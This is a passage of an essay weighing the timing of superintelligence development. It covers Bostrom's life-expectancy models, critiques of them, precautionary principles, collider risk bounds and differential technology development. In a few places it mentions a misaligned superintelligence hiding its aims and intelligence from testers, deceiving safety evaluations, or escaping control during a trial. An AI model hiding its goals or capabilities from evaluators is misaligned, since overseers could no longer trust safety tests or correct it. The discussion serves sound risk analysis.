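The threshold is so high because 1,400 years of remaining life is 35 times the current 40. At a 96% risk of everyone dying that day, people can still expect an average of 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 more years, compared with 40 without superintelligence. If superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. A better quality of life would raise it again. If the longer life were also twice as good, quality-adjusted life expectancy would increase at any risk up to about 67%, and if it were ten times as good, up to about 93%.

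### How long to wait

In Bostrom's second model, each year of safety work lowers the risk from launching superintelligence, so there is a reason to wait, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. But people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in AI risk saves more expected life than is lost to those deaths.

The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the mathematics. The ordinary death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and after a successful launch it drops to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. If the launch comes after *t* years, the expected remaining life of people now alive is

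E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

The first part counts the years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people who survive until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(*t*) is highest at

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

unless the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, in which case it is best to launch at once.

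Take a starting risk of 50%. That is a high estimate but not an eccentric one, since the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about that level. Suppose that safety work then removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, so that it drops from 50% to 45% and then to 40.5%. This makes *r* = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and

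*t** = (1/0.105) × ln(0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243) ≈ 9.4 years.

Another year's wait is worthwhile only if the fall in launch risk outweighs the deaths during that year. In the first year, waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so their deaths reduce overall survival by only about 1.25 points. By the tenth year, the risk has fallen to about 19%, and another year lowers it by only two more points. Deaths during that year now reduce survival by two points as well, because most of those people would have survived a launch. In the model, expected remaining life is about 910 years with a launch at the best date, against 700 with an immediate launch.

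Faster safety work can make the best wait before launch longer or shorter. From the same 50% starting risk, the best wait is 3.9 years if safety work halves the risk every year, because the risk soon becomes small. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once, since people would die waiting for hardly any improvement. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is very high and safety work reduces it steadily but slowly.

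### Discounting, quality and caution

Bostrom adds three complications in turn. He first discounts later years of life at 3% a year, so a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. Next, he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today. Finally, he adds risk aversion, so each extra year is worth slightly less the more years someone already has.

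| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15% |
| With discounting, and later life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| With discounting, better life and risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

All four waits are between six and twelve years, which is why Bostrom considers the broad pattern robust. However, discounting has a much larger effect on the simpler choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the ordinary 40 years to about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom's own results are consistent with this. With 3% discounting and no safety progress, he finds that it is best to launch at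 a 20% risk and never to launch at 50%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year.

Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion is mild. He remarks that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. He takes his measure of caution from studies in health economics, and someone exactly that cautious would refuse the bet. But the same person, with 40 years left, would accept a coin toss between immediate death and a little over 102 more years, which many people would surely refuse too. The studies measured how people value ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence of how anyone would value a 900th year of life.

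### Death rates for the young and the old

A less obvious assumption makes the model greatly overstate how many people would die during a short delay. The model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age, because that rate produces an average of 40 more years of life. But real death rates are low among the young and rise steeply in old age. Each year 62 million people die, which is less than 0.8% of a world population of more than eight billion.

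Whether waiting another year is worthwhile depends on how many people would die in that year. With an annual death rate of 0.8% instead of 2.5%, the best wait in the worked case is about 19 years, and the risk at launch falls to around 6%. A full calculation would give a somewhat shorter wait, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the wait would still be much longer than 9.4 years. This weakens the claim that the best delays are usually short, though it does not overturn the surgery analogy.

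People also differ in how long they would benefit from waiting. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that everybody would have after a successful launch. Waiting another year adds almost nothing to that person's risk of death, although it would when they are older, and it postpones any improvement in their quality of life.

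Many moral theories give extra weight to those who are worst off, which would favour developing AI faster. One could object that the old have already had a full life. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

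### Fast to build, slow to launch

The models so far assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today. In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time before a capable enough system exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to speed up sharply at the start of that pause, because researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities in their work.

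In one scenario, the system is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the annual rate jumps to 70% for almost four months and then to 25% for a year, before dropping back to 5% and eventually 2%. If the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the system is built, which lowers the risk to about 20%. If the people in charge could also hurry the first stage, the best plan would be to skip all five years and then take the same pause, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch much sooner, but at a risk of about 26%.

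The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, and the rates in the scenario are illustrative, not measured. Engineers can learn things from a finished system that they cannot learn from plans, but a very capable system might also be harder to test. In his criticism of Amodei, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence could recognise its situation and hide both its aims and its intelligence. If it succeeded, safety research would give false reassurance during what were supposed to be its most productive months.

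A developer also has to be in a position to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that lead at only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably need some agreement with rivals.

He also models safety tests, which a system either passes or fails. When tests are available, the best plan is to base the launch date on the results, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines can separate terrible systems from the rest but rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They improve the expected outcome only modestly, and only if decision-makers are willing to act on a bad result.

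### If superintelligence does not cure ageing

Raising the 1,400-year figure, which some readers have called arbitrary, would change little. Even if a successful launch abolished death altogether, the best wait in the worked case would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. The assumption that superintelligence stops ageing matters more. If it adds only 20 years to life expectancy, the best wait is 19.5 years, because there is less to gain from the launch and so more reason to make it safe first.

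Slow trials could mean that fewer people now alive benefit from superintelligence, but they give little reason to postpone it for those people's sake. If rejuvenation treatments reached people ten years after the launch instead of immediately, many people alive now would die in the meantime. But postponing the launch would not shorten that delay, and the best wait before launching grows by only about a month. Slow trials do give governments a reason to improve the trial system now, which would help patients whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

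Progress against ageing by other means would make a much bigger difference. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence. They might then reasonably wait 50 years to launch it, when it is much safer, because most of them could still expect to be alive. Their added risk of dying would be no greater than that of waiting less than ten years at present death rates. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if advanced AI is still decades away, but he gives no probability for it. Some readers saw this as a serious gap, and they have a point, since the surgery analogy depends on the claim that the patient has no gentler treatment.

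### Future people

Bostrom concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It leaves out future people and treats timing as if somebody could choose a date. In replies to readers of the online version, Bostrom added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the correct one overall. He regards it as one part of a more plausible ethics, perhaps like one group in a parliament.

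Häggström does not accept this defence. He finds the focus on existing people especially odd coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped greatly to make the far future a subject of moral philosophy. Häggström objects that Bostrom can reply "these are only calculations" whenever someone criticises the case for speed, and he thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first. The analysis that includes future generations has not yet appeared, and Häggström fears that superintelligence may arrive first.

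Philosophers often study one view at a time, and it is reasonable to do so here. But the paper's abstract describes developing superintelligence as "more like undergoing risky surgery" without adding that this holds only if future people do not count. Unlike a patient's death in surgery, human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Readers who remember the analogy but forget the assumption will draw a much stronger conclusion than the models support.

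Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His formulas therefore treat a 19% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 19% of people. Most of us would consider both dreadful, but in the second, humanity survives and children are still born. A defender of the models could answer that killing some people to benefit others is worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead. That may be right, but the models leave out that moral consideration, just as they leave out concern for future generations.

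Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose people now alive would give up a tenth of their expected remaining life for everyone who might come after them. In the worked case, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. They could make this choice without valuing future people as much as themselves or expecting there to be trillions of them.

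Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, raised another objection in the comments on Bostrom's paper: if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and people alive today might never have been born. The objection has some force, although no earlier generation had a comparable prospect of defeating ageing. Bostrom replied that governments mostly benefit their current citizens and spend far less on later generations, so the person-affecting view is closer to actual politics than the opposite view. Habryka pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, and said that valuing future people less is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

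### What people want

Häggström's second objection is that the models measure only how long and how well people live, while people also care about other things. He suggests asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects the answer would not be 95%, 20% or even 1%, and that most people would find the question bizarre. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they want and would benefit from a longer life more than they realise, and he rejects that reply when it is used to justify a 95% chance that everybody dies. He adds that nobody has asked the world's population for its consent, which is an objection to premise 4, about who is entitled to impose the risk.

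His prediction about the average person is a plausible guess. People who say they wouldn't want to live to 1,000 may be imagining centuries of frailty, and the evidence from the hospital patients in their eighties suggests that the wish to go on living fades less than younger people suppose. Still, people who want to live longer are not necessarily willing to risk everyone's lives for it.

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, made a similar objection in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. Existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit argued that even a person-affecting view ought to include these interests, because they belong to people now alive. Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences, but thought that some of them cancel out, because concern for children favours waiting while concern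 for ageing parents favours speed. That reply covers relatives who are already alive, but not the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom agreed would need a separate analysis.

### Giving weight to people now alive

Matthew Barnett argues for giving people now alive much more weight than many advocates of delay do. He co-founded the AI company Mechanize, so he has a stake in the outcome, but his argument does not depend on that stake. He starts with the usual case for delay, which compares an AI catastrophe to a giant asteroid impact. The asteroid would end civilisation for good, so preventing it seems to matter more than almost anything else, and a few decades of lost medical progress look trivial in comparison.

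Barnett thinks the comparison fails. AI systems that killed or replaced humanity might build their own civilisation, and a strict utilitarian, who counts all welfare equally, could not assume that such a future would be worthless. He thinks people who still call it a catastrophe are often expressing a preference for the human species. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but that is a reason to care about existing people, who also die if cures come late. Barnett concludes that someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% has good personal reasons to favour speed, while someone who puts it above 50% has good reasons to favour delay.

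Critics answered that Barnett was assuming what he needed to prove, because nobody knows whether a civilisation of AI systems would contain any experience, let alone happiness. He replied that, given this uncertainty, such a civilisation might also be better than ours. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that only humans matter, but it is a weaker argument for speed. If people wait, they can still find out whether AI systems have experiences before deciding, and they could not reverse the decision once AI systems had replaced them.

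His thresholds also leave out how much a delay would reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching at once is best when the risk is below about 19%, close to Barnett's 15%. If safety work halves the risk each year, that limit drops to about 3%. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could therefore disagree about whether to launch at once, even if neither gives weight to future generations.

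Survey evidence gives Barnett some support. Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Most did not regard extinction as uniquely bad, but many more did when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences. So the person-affecting view may describe people's first responses better than their considered beliefs.

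## The case for weighing the risks first

Bostrom's models add gains and losses together, so a large enough gain can outweigh almost any danger. People who would weigh the risks first object to starting with this sum. They first ask whether a project's risk is acceptable, and consider benefits only when choosing among the projects that pass. On this view, a cure for cancer cannot justify a project that might kill everyone.

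Risks and benefits are hard to measure on the same scale, which is one reason to consider them separately. In *Dangerous Science*, Rozell (2020) compares ways of valuing research, such as counting patents or asking experts, and concludes that none is reliable or universally acceptable. A formal risk-benefit analysis failed to settle the dispute over H5N1 bird flu research. The harms were also uncertain, with estimates of the virus's death rate among infected people ranging from 1% to 60%. Rozell would use such analyses to look for safer ways of doing an experiment, not to decide whether it should go ahead.

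Putting risks first is usually called the precautionary principle, though the term covers a family of rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. At the Wingspread conference in 1998, a group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists went further, calling for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established and placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Neither version excludes benefits altogether, so a stricter view that does exclude them needs a separate justification.

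### Losses that nobody can reverse

A later government can lift a ban on a useful technology, although too late for anyone who has died in the meantime. If a technology causes human extinction, nobody is left to correct the mistake of allowing it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be worth giving up some benefit to keep a choice open, even for someone who does not mind risk.

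Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 20% chance of causing a permanent loss of 200. The expected value of going ahead now is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

Now suppose that people can wait and find out which kind of technology it is, but that waiting reduces the expected value by 10. They will then go ahead only if it is the good kind, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. If they learn nothing by waiting, they simply lose 10. The argument therefore supports delay only when people use it to learn something.

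Repetition makes irreversible risks worse. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* points out that ruin becomes a statistical certainty if people keep doing the thing that risks it. At a 1% risk each time, ruin is more likely than not after 69 attempts. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a risk that seems tolerable for one model may be intolerable for the whole series. But this assumes each model carries the same risk. If each model carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 1%, the total risk would never reach 2%.

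Bostrom compares invention to drawing white and black balls from an urn. His comparison also concerns irreversibility, because people cannot put the balls back. In a 2019 paper he argued that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which governments cannot reliably stop dangerous individuals or one another. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. His possible remedies were therefore much stronger policing and global governance rather than an end to invention.

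The urn analogy shows why a good record so far is only limited reassurance, but it isn't evidence of how many black balls remain. Whether superintelligence is one depends on facts about AI. People can also study a technology while they develop it, which they can't do with a ball still in the urn.

### Who has to prove what

Defenders of the Wingspread rule usually want developers to prove that a technology meets some agreed standard of safety. This is less than the proof of perfect safety that critics say nobody can give. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to investigate. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, who makes this point, would require opponents to offer some evidence that serious harm is possible and developers to supply the information needed for approval. This division seems well suited to frontier AI, where outsiders can describe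 a danger but often cannot test for it without the developer's help.

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues from history that governments have repeatedly acted too late on hazards such as asbestos, while many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation at all. In others, the regulation was mild and easy to undo, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that regulators tend to err towards delay, but weaker evidence for stopping frontier AI research, because that would mean giving up much more than requiring a warning label does.

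A burden of proof also raises a practical difficulty, like the one Hans Jonas saw in recombinant DNA. A superintelligence that escaped control during its trial might itself be the catastrophe the trial was meant to prevent. If no possible test could satisfy the regulator, the burden of proof would amount to a ban. Anyone who supports this burden but opposes a ban needs to say what evidence would be enough.

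### Doubts about the benefits

Critics can also ask developers to prove that the benefits are real. The 2025 draft chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* replies to people who would speed up AI development despite its energy use, in the hope that superintelligence will solve climate change. It argues that a system with the greatest possible intelligence might need so much computing power and time that its answer would come too late, while a more limited system might lack the ability the problem requires. In any case, poverty and climate change persist partly because people will not cooperate, and governments could refuse to sign even a fair treaty drafted by a brilliant AI system.

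The point about cooperation is a good one, but it applies to some problems more than others. Cheap clean energy would reduce the need for a treaty, and a cure for Alzheimer's would not need one. The chapter also doubts that fluency in language will lead to scientific creativity, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 largely undercut that doubt. It warns that the attempt to build superintelligence could itself cause extinction through climate change, but does not estimate how much warming AI would add.

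Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, asks whether general intelligence is as valuable as people assume. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, compared with about 300,000 for *Homo sapiens*. Intelligence does not seem to have helped species survive mass extinctions, and larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction today because they breed more slowly. Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it, for example through nuclear weapons. Most writers on AI risk worry about misaligned goals, but Klotz thinks that even a well-aligned system would bring this danger, because its power to change the world would exceed its ability to predict the results.

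The comparison between horseshoe crabs and *Homo sapiens* is uneven because it sets a whole lineage against a single species. Klotz concedes that today's survivors are a biased sample, and that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. More importantly, people mostly want AI for benefits such as cures for diseases, which are worth having however long the species lasts. Klotz uses the precautionary principle to place the burden of proof on those who would build general AI, not to call for a ban, so he needs to show only that its value is uncertain.

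### Humanity as the stake

Jonas later defended a much stricter limit in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He argued that the existence or essence of humanity must never "be made a stake in the hazards of action", as quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*. People can earn back money lost on a failed investment, but extinction would remove everyone for whom gains and losses matter, so on this view no gain could make up for it.

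Individuals also have to be alive to enjoy anything, yet they sensibly accept a small risk of dying on the way to a concert. But they choose that risk for themselves, as Bostrom's surgery patient does, and other people carry on if they die. These differences are a good reason to treat extinction as a special case, but not to give it absolute priority. If any chance of extinction outweighed every other concern, people would have to spend nearly everything they had to reduce a risk of one in a billion to one in two billion.

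Jonas also proposed a "heuristics of fear," under which people should give more weight to bad forecasts when forecasts conflict. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that when Jonas said people ought to fear for future generations, he meant more than that such fear would be fitting or useful. Critics answer that if scientists discount good news, they will end up with false beliefs. The best response is to treat Jonas's rule as a guide to action rather than belief. Toxicologists commonly set a limit for humans by taking a dose that seems acceptable for animals and dividing it by 100, though they do not believe that humans are 100 times more sensitive. Similarly, a government could prepare for an AI catastrophe without believing that one is likely.

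### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006, based on a principle called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin can give absurd advice. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, because 6 is more than 5, even if the second is 99% likely to pay 15. Gardiner therefore adapted four conditions from John Rawls and would apply maximin only where they hold:

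1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

If the choice is between building superintelligence soon and holding off, Gardiner's first condition is largely met. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% risk of extinction on one occasion and more than 50% on another. *'We simply do not know'* distinguishes cases where no probability is available from those where it lies within a known range, say between 1% and 10%. If experts could agree on such a range for AI, the first condition might fail, but they might then know enough to decide without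 maximin.

The fourth condition is meant to exclude fantasies. Hopster notes that several philosophers have a version of it, including Henry Shue, who calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". The risk from AI seems to meet this condition. Current systems sometimes pursue goals that their designers did not intend, and MIRI points out that the three most cited living AI scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Expert concern does not prove that the danger is large, but Gardiner requires only that it be credible.

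The third condition is hard to apply. Extinction is certainly unacceptable, but the cautious option must also have a tolerable worst case. If humanity holds off, it might die out in a pandemic that better AI would have prevented. Maximin gives no reason to prefer either option if both have extinction as their worst case. A defender could reply that extinction is much less likely without superintelligence. That may be true, but the reply relies on comparing probabilities, which are missing or insecure under the first condition.

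The second condition, that people care little about gains above what the present world guarantees, is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. A patient with a fatal disease cares a great deal about such gains, as Bostrom's surgery analogy illustrates. The condition is more plausible for humanity as a whole, since later generations could still enjoy most of the benefits after a delay. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. AI might meet that version, but only for people who already agree with Jonas.

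*There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner more directly by denying that any single formula can capture precaution. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that, taken together, they match our intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. AI developers could likewise adopt cautious practices, such as advancing in small steps, without first settling whether all four conditions hold.

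### What a physics experiment may risk

Particle physics offers a cleaner test of whether benefits can justify a remote risk of catastrophe, because the benefit was almost purely knowledge. In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began colliding gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that a collision might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert every nucleus it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also noted that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group used the survival of the stars to calculate that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this a safe and stringent bound.

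The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that figure by a world population of 6 billion:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

He thought nobody would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths is standard in risk analysis, though the leader of the safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd". By the same calculation, a second group's most cautious bound on the risk, about 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths.

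The figure of 120 is an upper bound, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. He objects that scientists presented the bound as sufficient reassurance without asking how low it had to be. The first group said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, 2 in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63%.

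Kent also compared the bound with British policy on nuclear waste, which treated a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people as unacceptable. Treating the world's population consistently would require a yearly risk far below

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵,

which is about two million times lower than the collider bound. Counting future generations would lower the limit further.

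The collider case does not fully support the view that benefits count only after the risk has passed a test. Kent grants that no risk is worth taking without some benefit, and that a discovery in physics might one day save many lives. He also asks how many certain deaths the public would accept for the experiment, which people can't answer without considering what the experiment is worth. The case better supports his practical advice to agree on limits well in advance and to involve experts who have no stake in the result. AI companies promise far more than particle physicists did, but the stakes are larger too. With eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths.

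### When the safety argument may be wrong

A very low estimate of risk can be misleading even if every step looks right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of catastrophe only if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

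Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure.

Serious flaws in scientific work are not rare. One statistical estimate suggests that if all journals examined papers as closely as the leading ones do, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years before researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument. The gap was that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are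 harmless, since nobody would be around to observe the opposite. The researchers repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of reasoning seems trustworthy to that degree. An error rate of one in a million would be excellent in everyday science, but an earlier paper by Kent, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls it "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. Using several independent arguments can strengthen a safety case. For CERN's larger collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or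 would already have destroyed certain stars. Ord and colleagues praised this combination of arguments but still wanted more analysis before the collider ran.

For AI, the point applies mainly to developers who claim that a system is very safe. In a hypothetical case, tests suggest a risk of one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the system deceived its testers and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it did. The overall risk is then about 0.5%. A system that hid its aims, as Häggström fears, could cause this kind of error.

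The same formula also reduces very high estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its statement, MIRI argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI concludes that extinction is "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

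Anyone who accepts this conclusion hardly needs a precautionary principle, because an ordinary expected-value calculation is enough to reject a project that will probably kill everyone. But the argument is about systems that do not yet exist, and it may contain a flaw. Suppose extinction is 95% likely if the argument is sound and 10% likely if it is not, and there is a one-in-four chance that it is unsound. The overall risk is then about 74%. Doubts of this size make extinction less likely but still leave the project far from safe.

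### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle is self-defeating. He takes it to require governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation creates possible risks of its own, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. For example, a ban on frontier AI research might prevent a disaster, but it might also leave the world without tools for stopping the next pandemic. Sunstein thinks weaker versions of the principle are trivial, because everyone already agrees that governments may act without absolute proof.

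The charge of triviality is easier to answer, since officials have often cited a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. To answer the charge of incoherence, defenders need to say which dangers count. Ord and colleagues address a similar worry about their own argument with the example of dropping a pencil. Dropping it might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and without a plausible mechanism either way, the two possibilities cancel out. Precaution can guide a decision only when the dangers are credible and unequal. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic harm.

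Steel turns this reply into a test. A version of the principle is consistent only if it does not forbid the precaution it recommends. A rule against credible risks of extinction would forbid launching a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control, but it would allow a ten-year delay unless the delay created a comparable danger. An asteroid impact is far too unlikely to count, at one in 100 million a year by an estimate Kent cites. An engineered pandemic might count, although more capable AI could make one more or less likely.

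A permanent ban would be less likely to pass the test, because enforcing it might require close surveillance of computing everywhere, and a government with that much power could itself become a lasting catastrophe. Steel also requires the precaution to be the least burdensome one that passes. If governments could restrain the most dangerous systems while leaving medical AI alone, a halt to all frontier research would not meet this requirement.

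## The case for favouring beneficial applications and restraining harmful ones

People who would restrain the most dangerous AI systems but leave medical AI alone deny premise 3, that nobody could get the same benefits more safely. If there is a safer way to get the same medicines, their value is a reason to choose the safer way.

Differential technology development is mainly about the order in which technologies arrive, rather than about picking good ones over bad ones, because a dangerous technology does less damage if protection against it arrives first.

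### The order of arrival

Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, in *Existential Risks*. He doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. Governments and funders have more influence over how fast each technology develops, and so over which comes first. Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear to arrive before new biological weapons.

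Suppose that a tool for making new pathogens will exist in 10 years and a defence against them in 15, and that each year without the defence carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The risk over the five-year gap is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

If funders bring the defence forward by three years, the risk falls to about 4%. If governments also delay the tool by two years, the gap between the two disappears. The world gets both technologies in every case. Bringing both forward by three years would leave the gap unchanged, which is why Bostrom called developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral" for security.

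Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for research funders, regulators and companies in *Differential technology development* (2022), published in its final version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They offer it as one way to find policies, which officials should then judge on wider grounds.

In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on the joint paper, Sandberg imagines histories in which inventions came in a different order. Nothing obvious prevented people from inventing vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and that order would have spared the Americas enormous epidemics. Sandberg suspects that people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. If so, a ban can only delay a technology, and its value depends on how people use the delay.

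### Safety, defence and substitution

Three kinds of technology can reduce the harm from a dangerous one. Safety technologies modify it. Carbon capture, for instance, reduces a coal plant's emissions, and electronic locks introduced in the 1960s made nuclear weapons harder to misuse. Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but reduce the harm it can do. Cryptographers are replacing today's codes with ones that a future quantum computer could not break, and they are trying to finish before such a computer exists. Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

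Solar power is also the best evidence that deliberate support can change which technologies arrive first. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut the price to about 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰). People who bought modules before they were competitive helped to make them so. The nuclear locks are a warning about adding safety late. Military commanders resented them, and Sandberg notes that the codes may have been set to all zeros.

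The joint paper gives two general conditions for the strategy. People must be able to foresee or detect what a technology will do, and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandberg adds more specific conditions. A protective technology should act directly on the problem, improve on something that already exists, and have effects that people can measure without first settling a moral dispute. It must also be safe itself.

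Having several independent funders makes a valuable protective project more likely to be funded. Suppose each of ten foundations has a one-in-five chance of recognising such a project. The chance that at least one of them pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. If each of ten laboratories has a one-in-five chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment safe, the chance that at least one runs it is also about 89%. Sandberg therefore has more hope for speeding up protective research than for slowing down dangerous research, and expects it to meet less political resistance, since researchers welcome new money and fight cuts.

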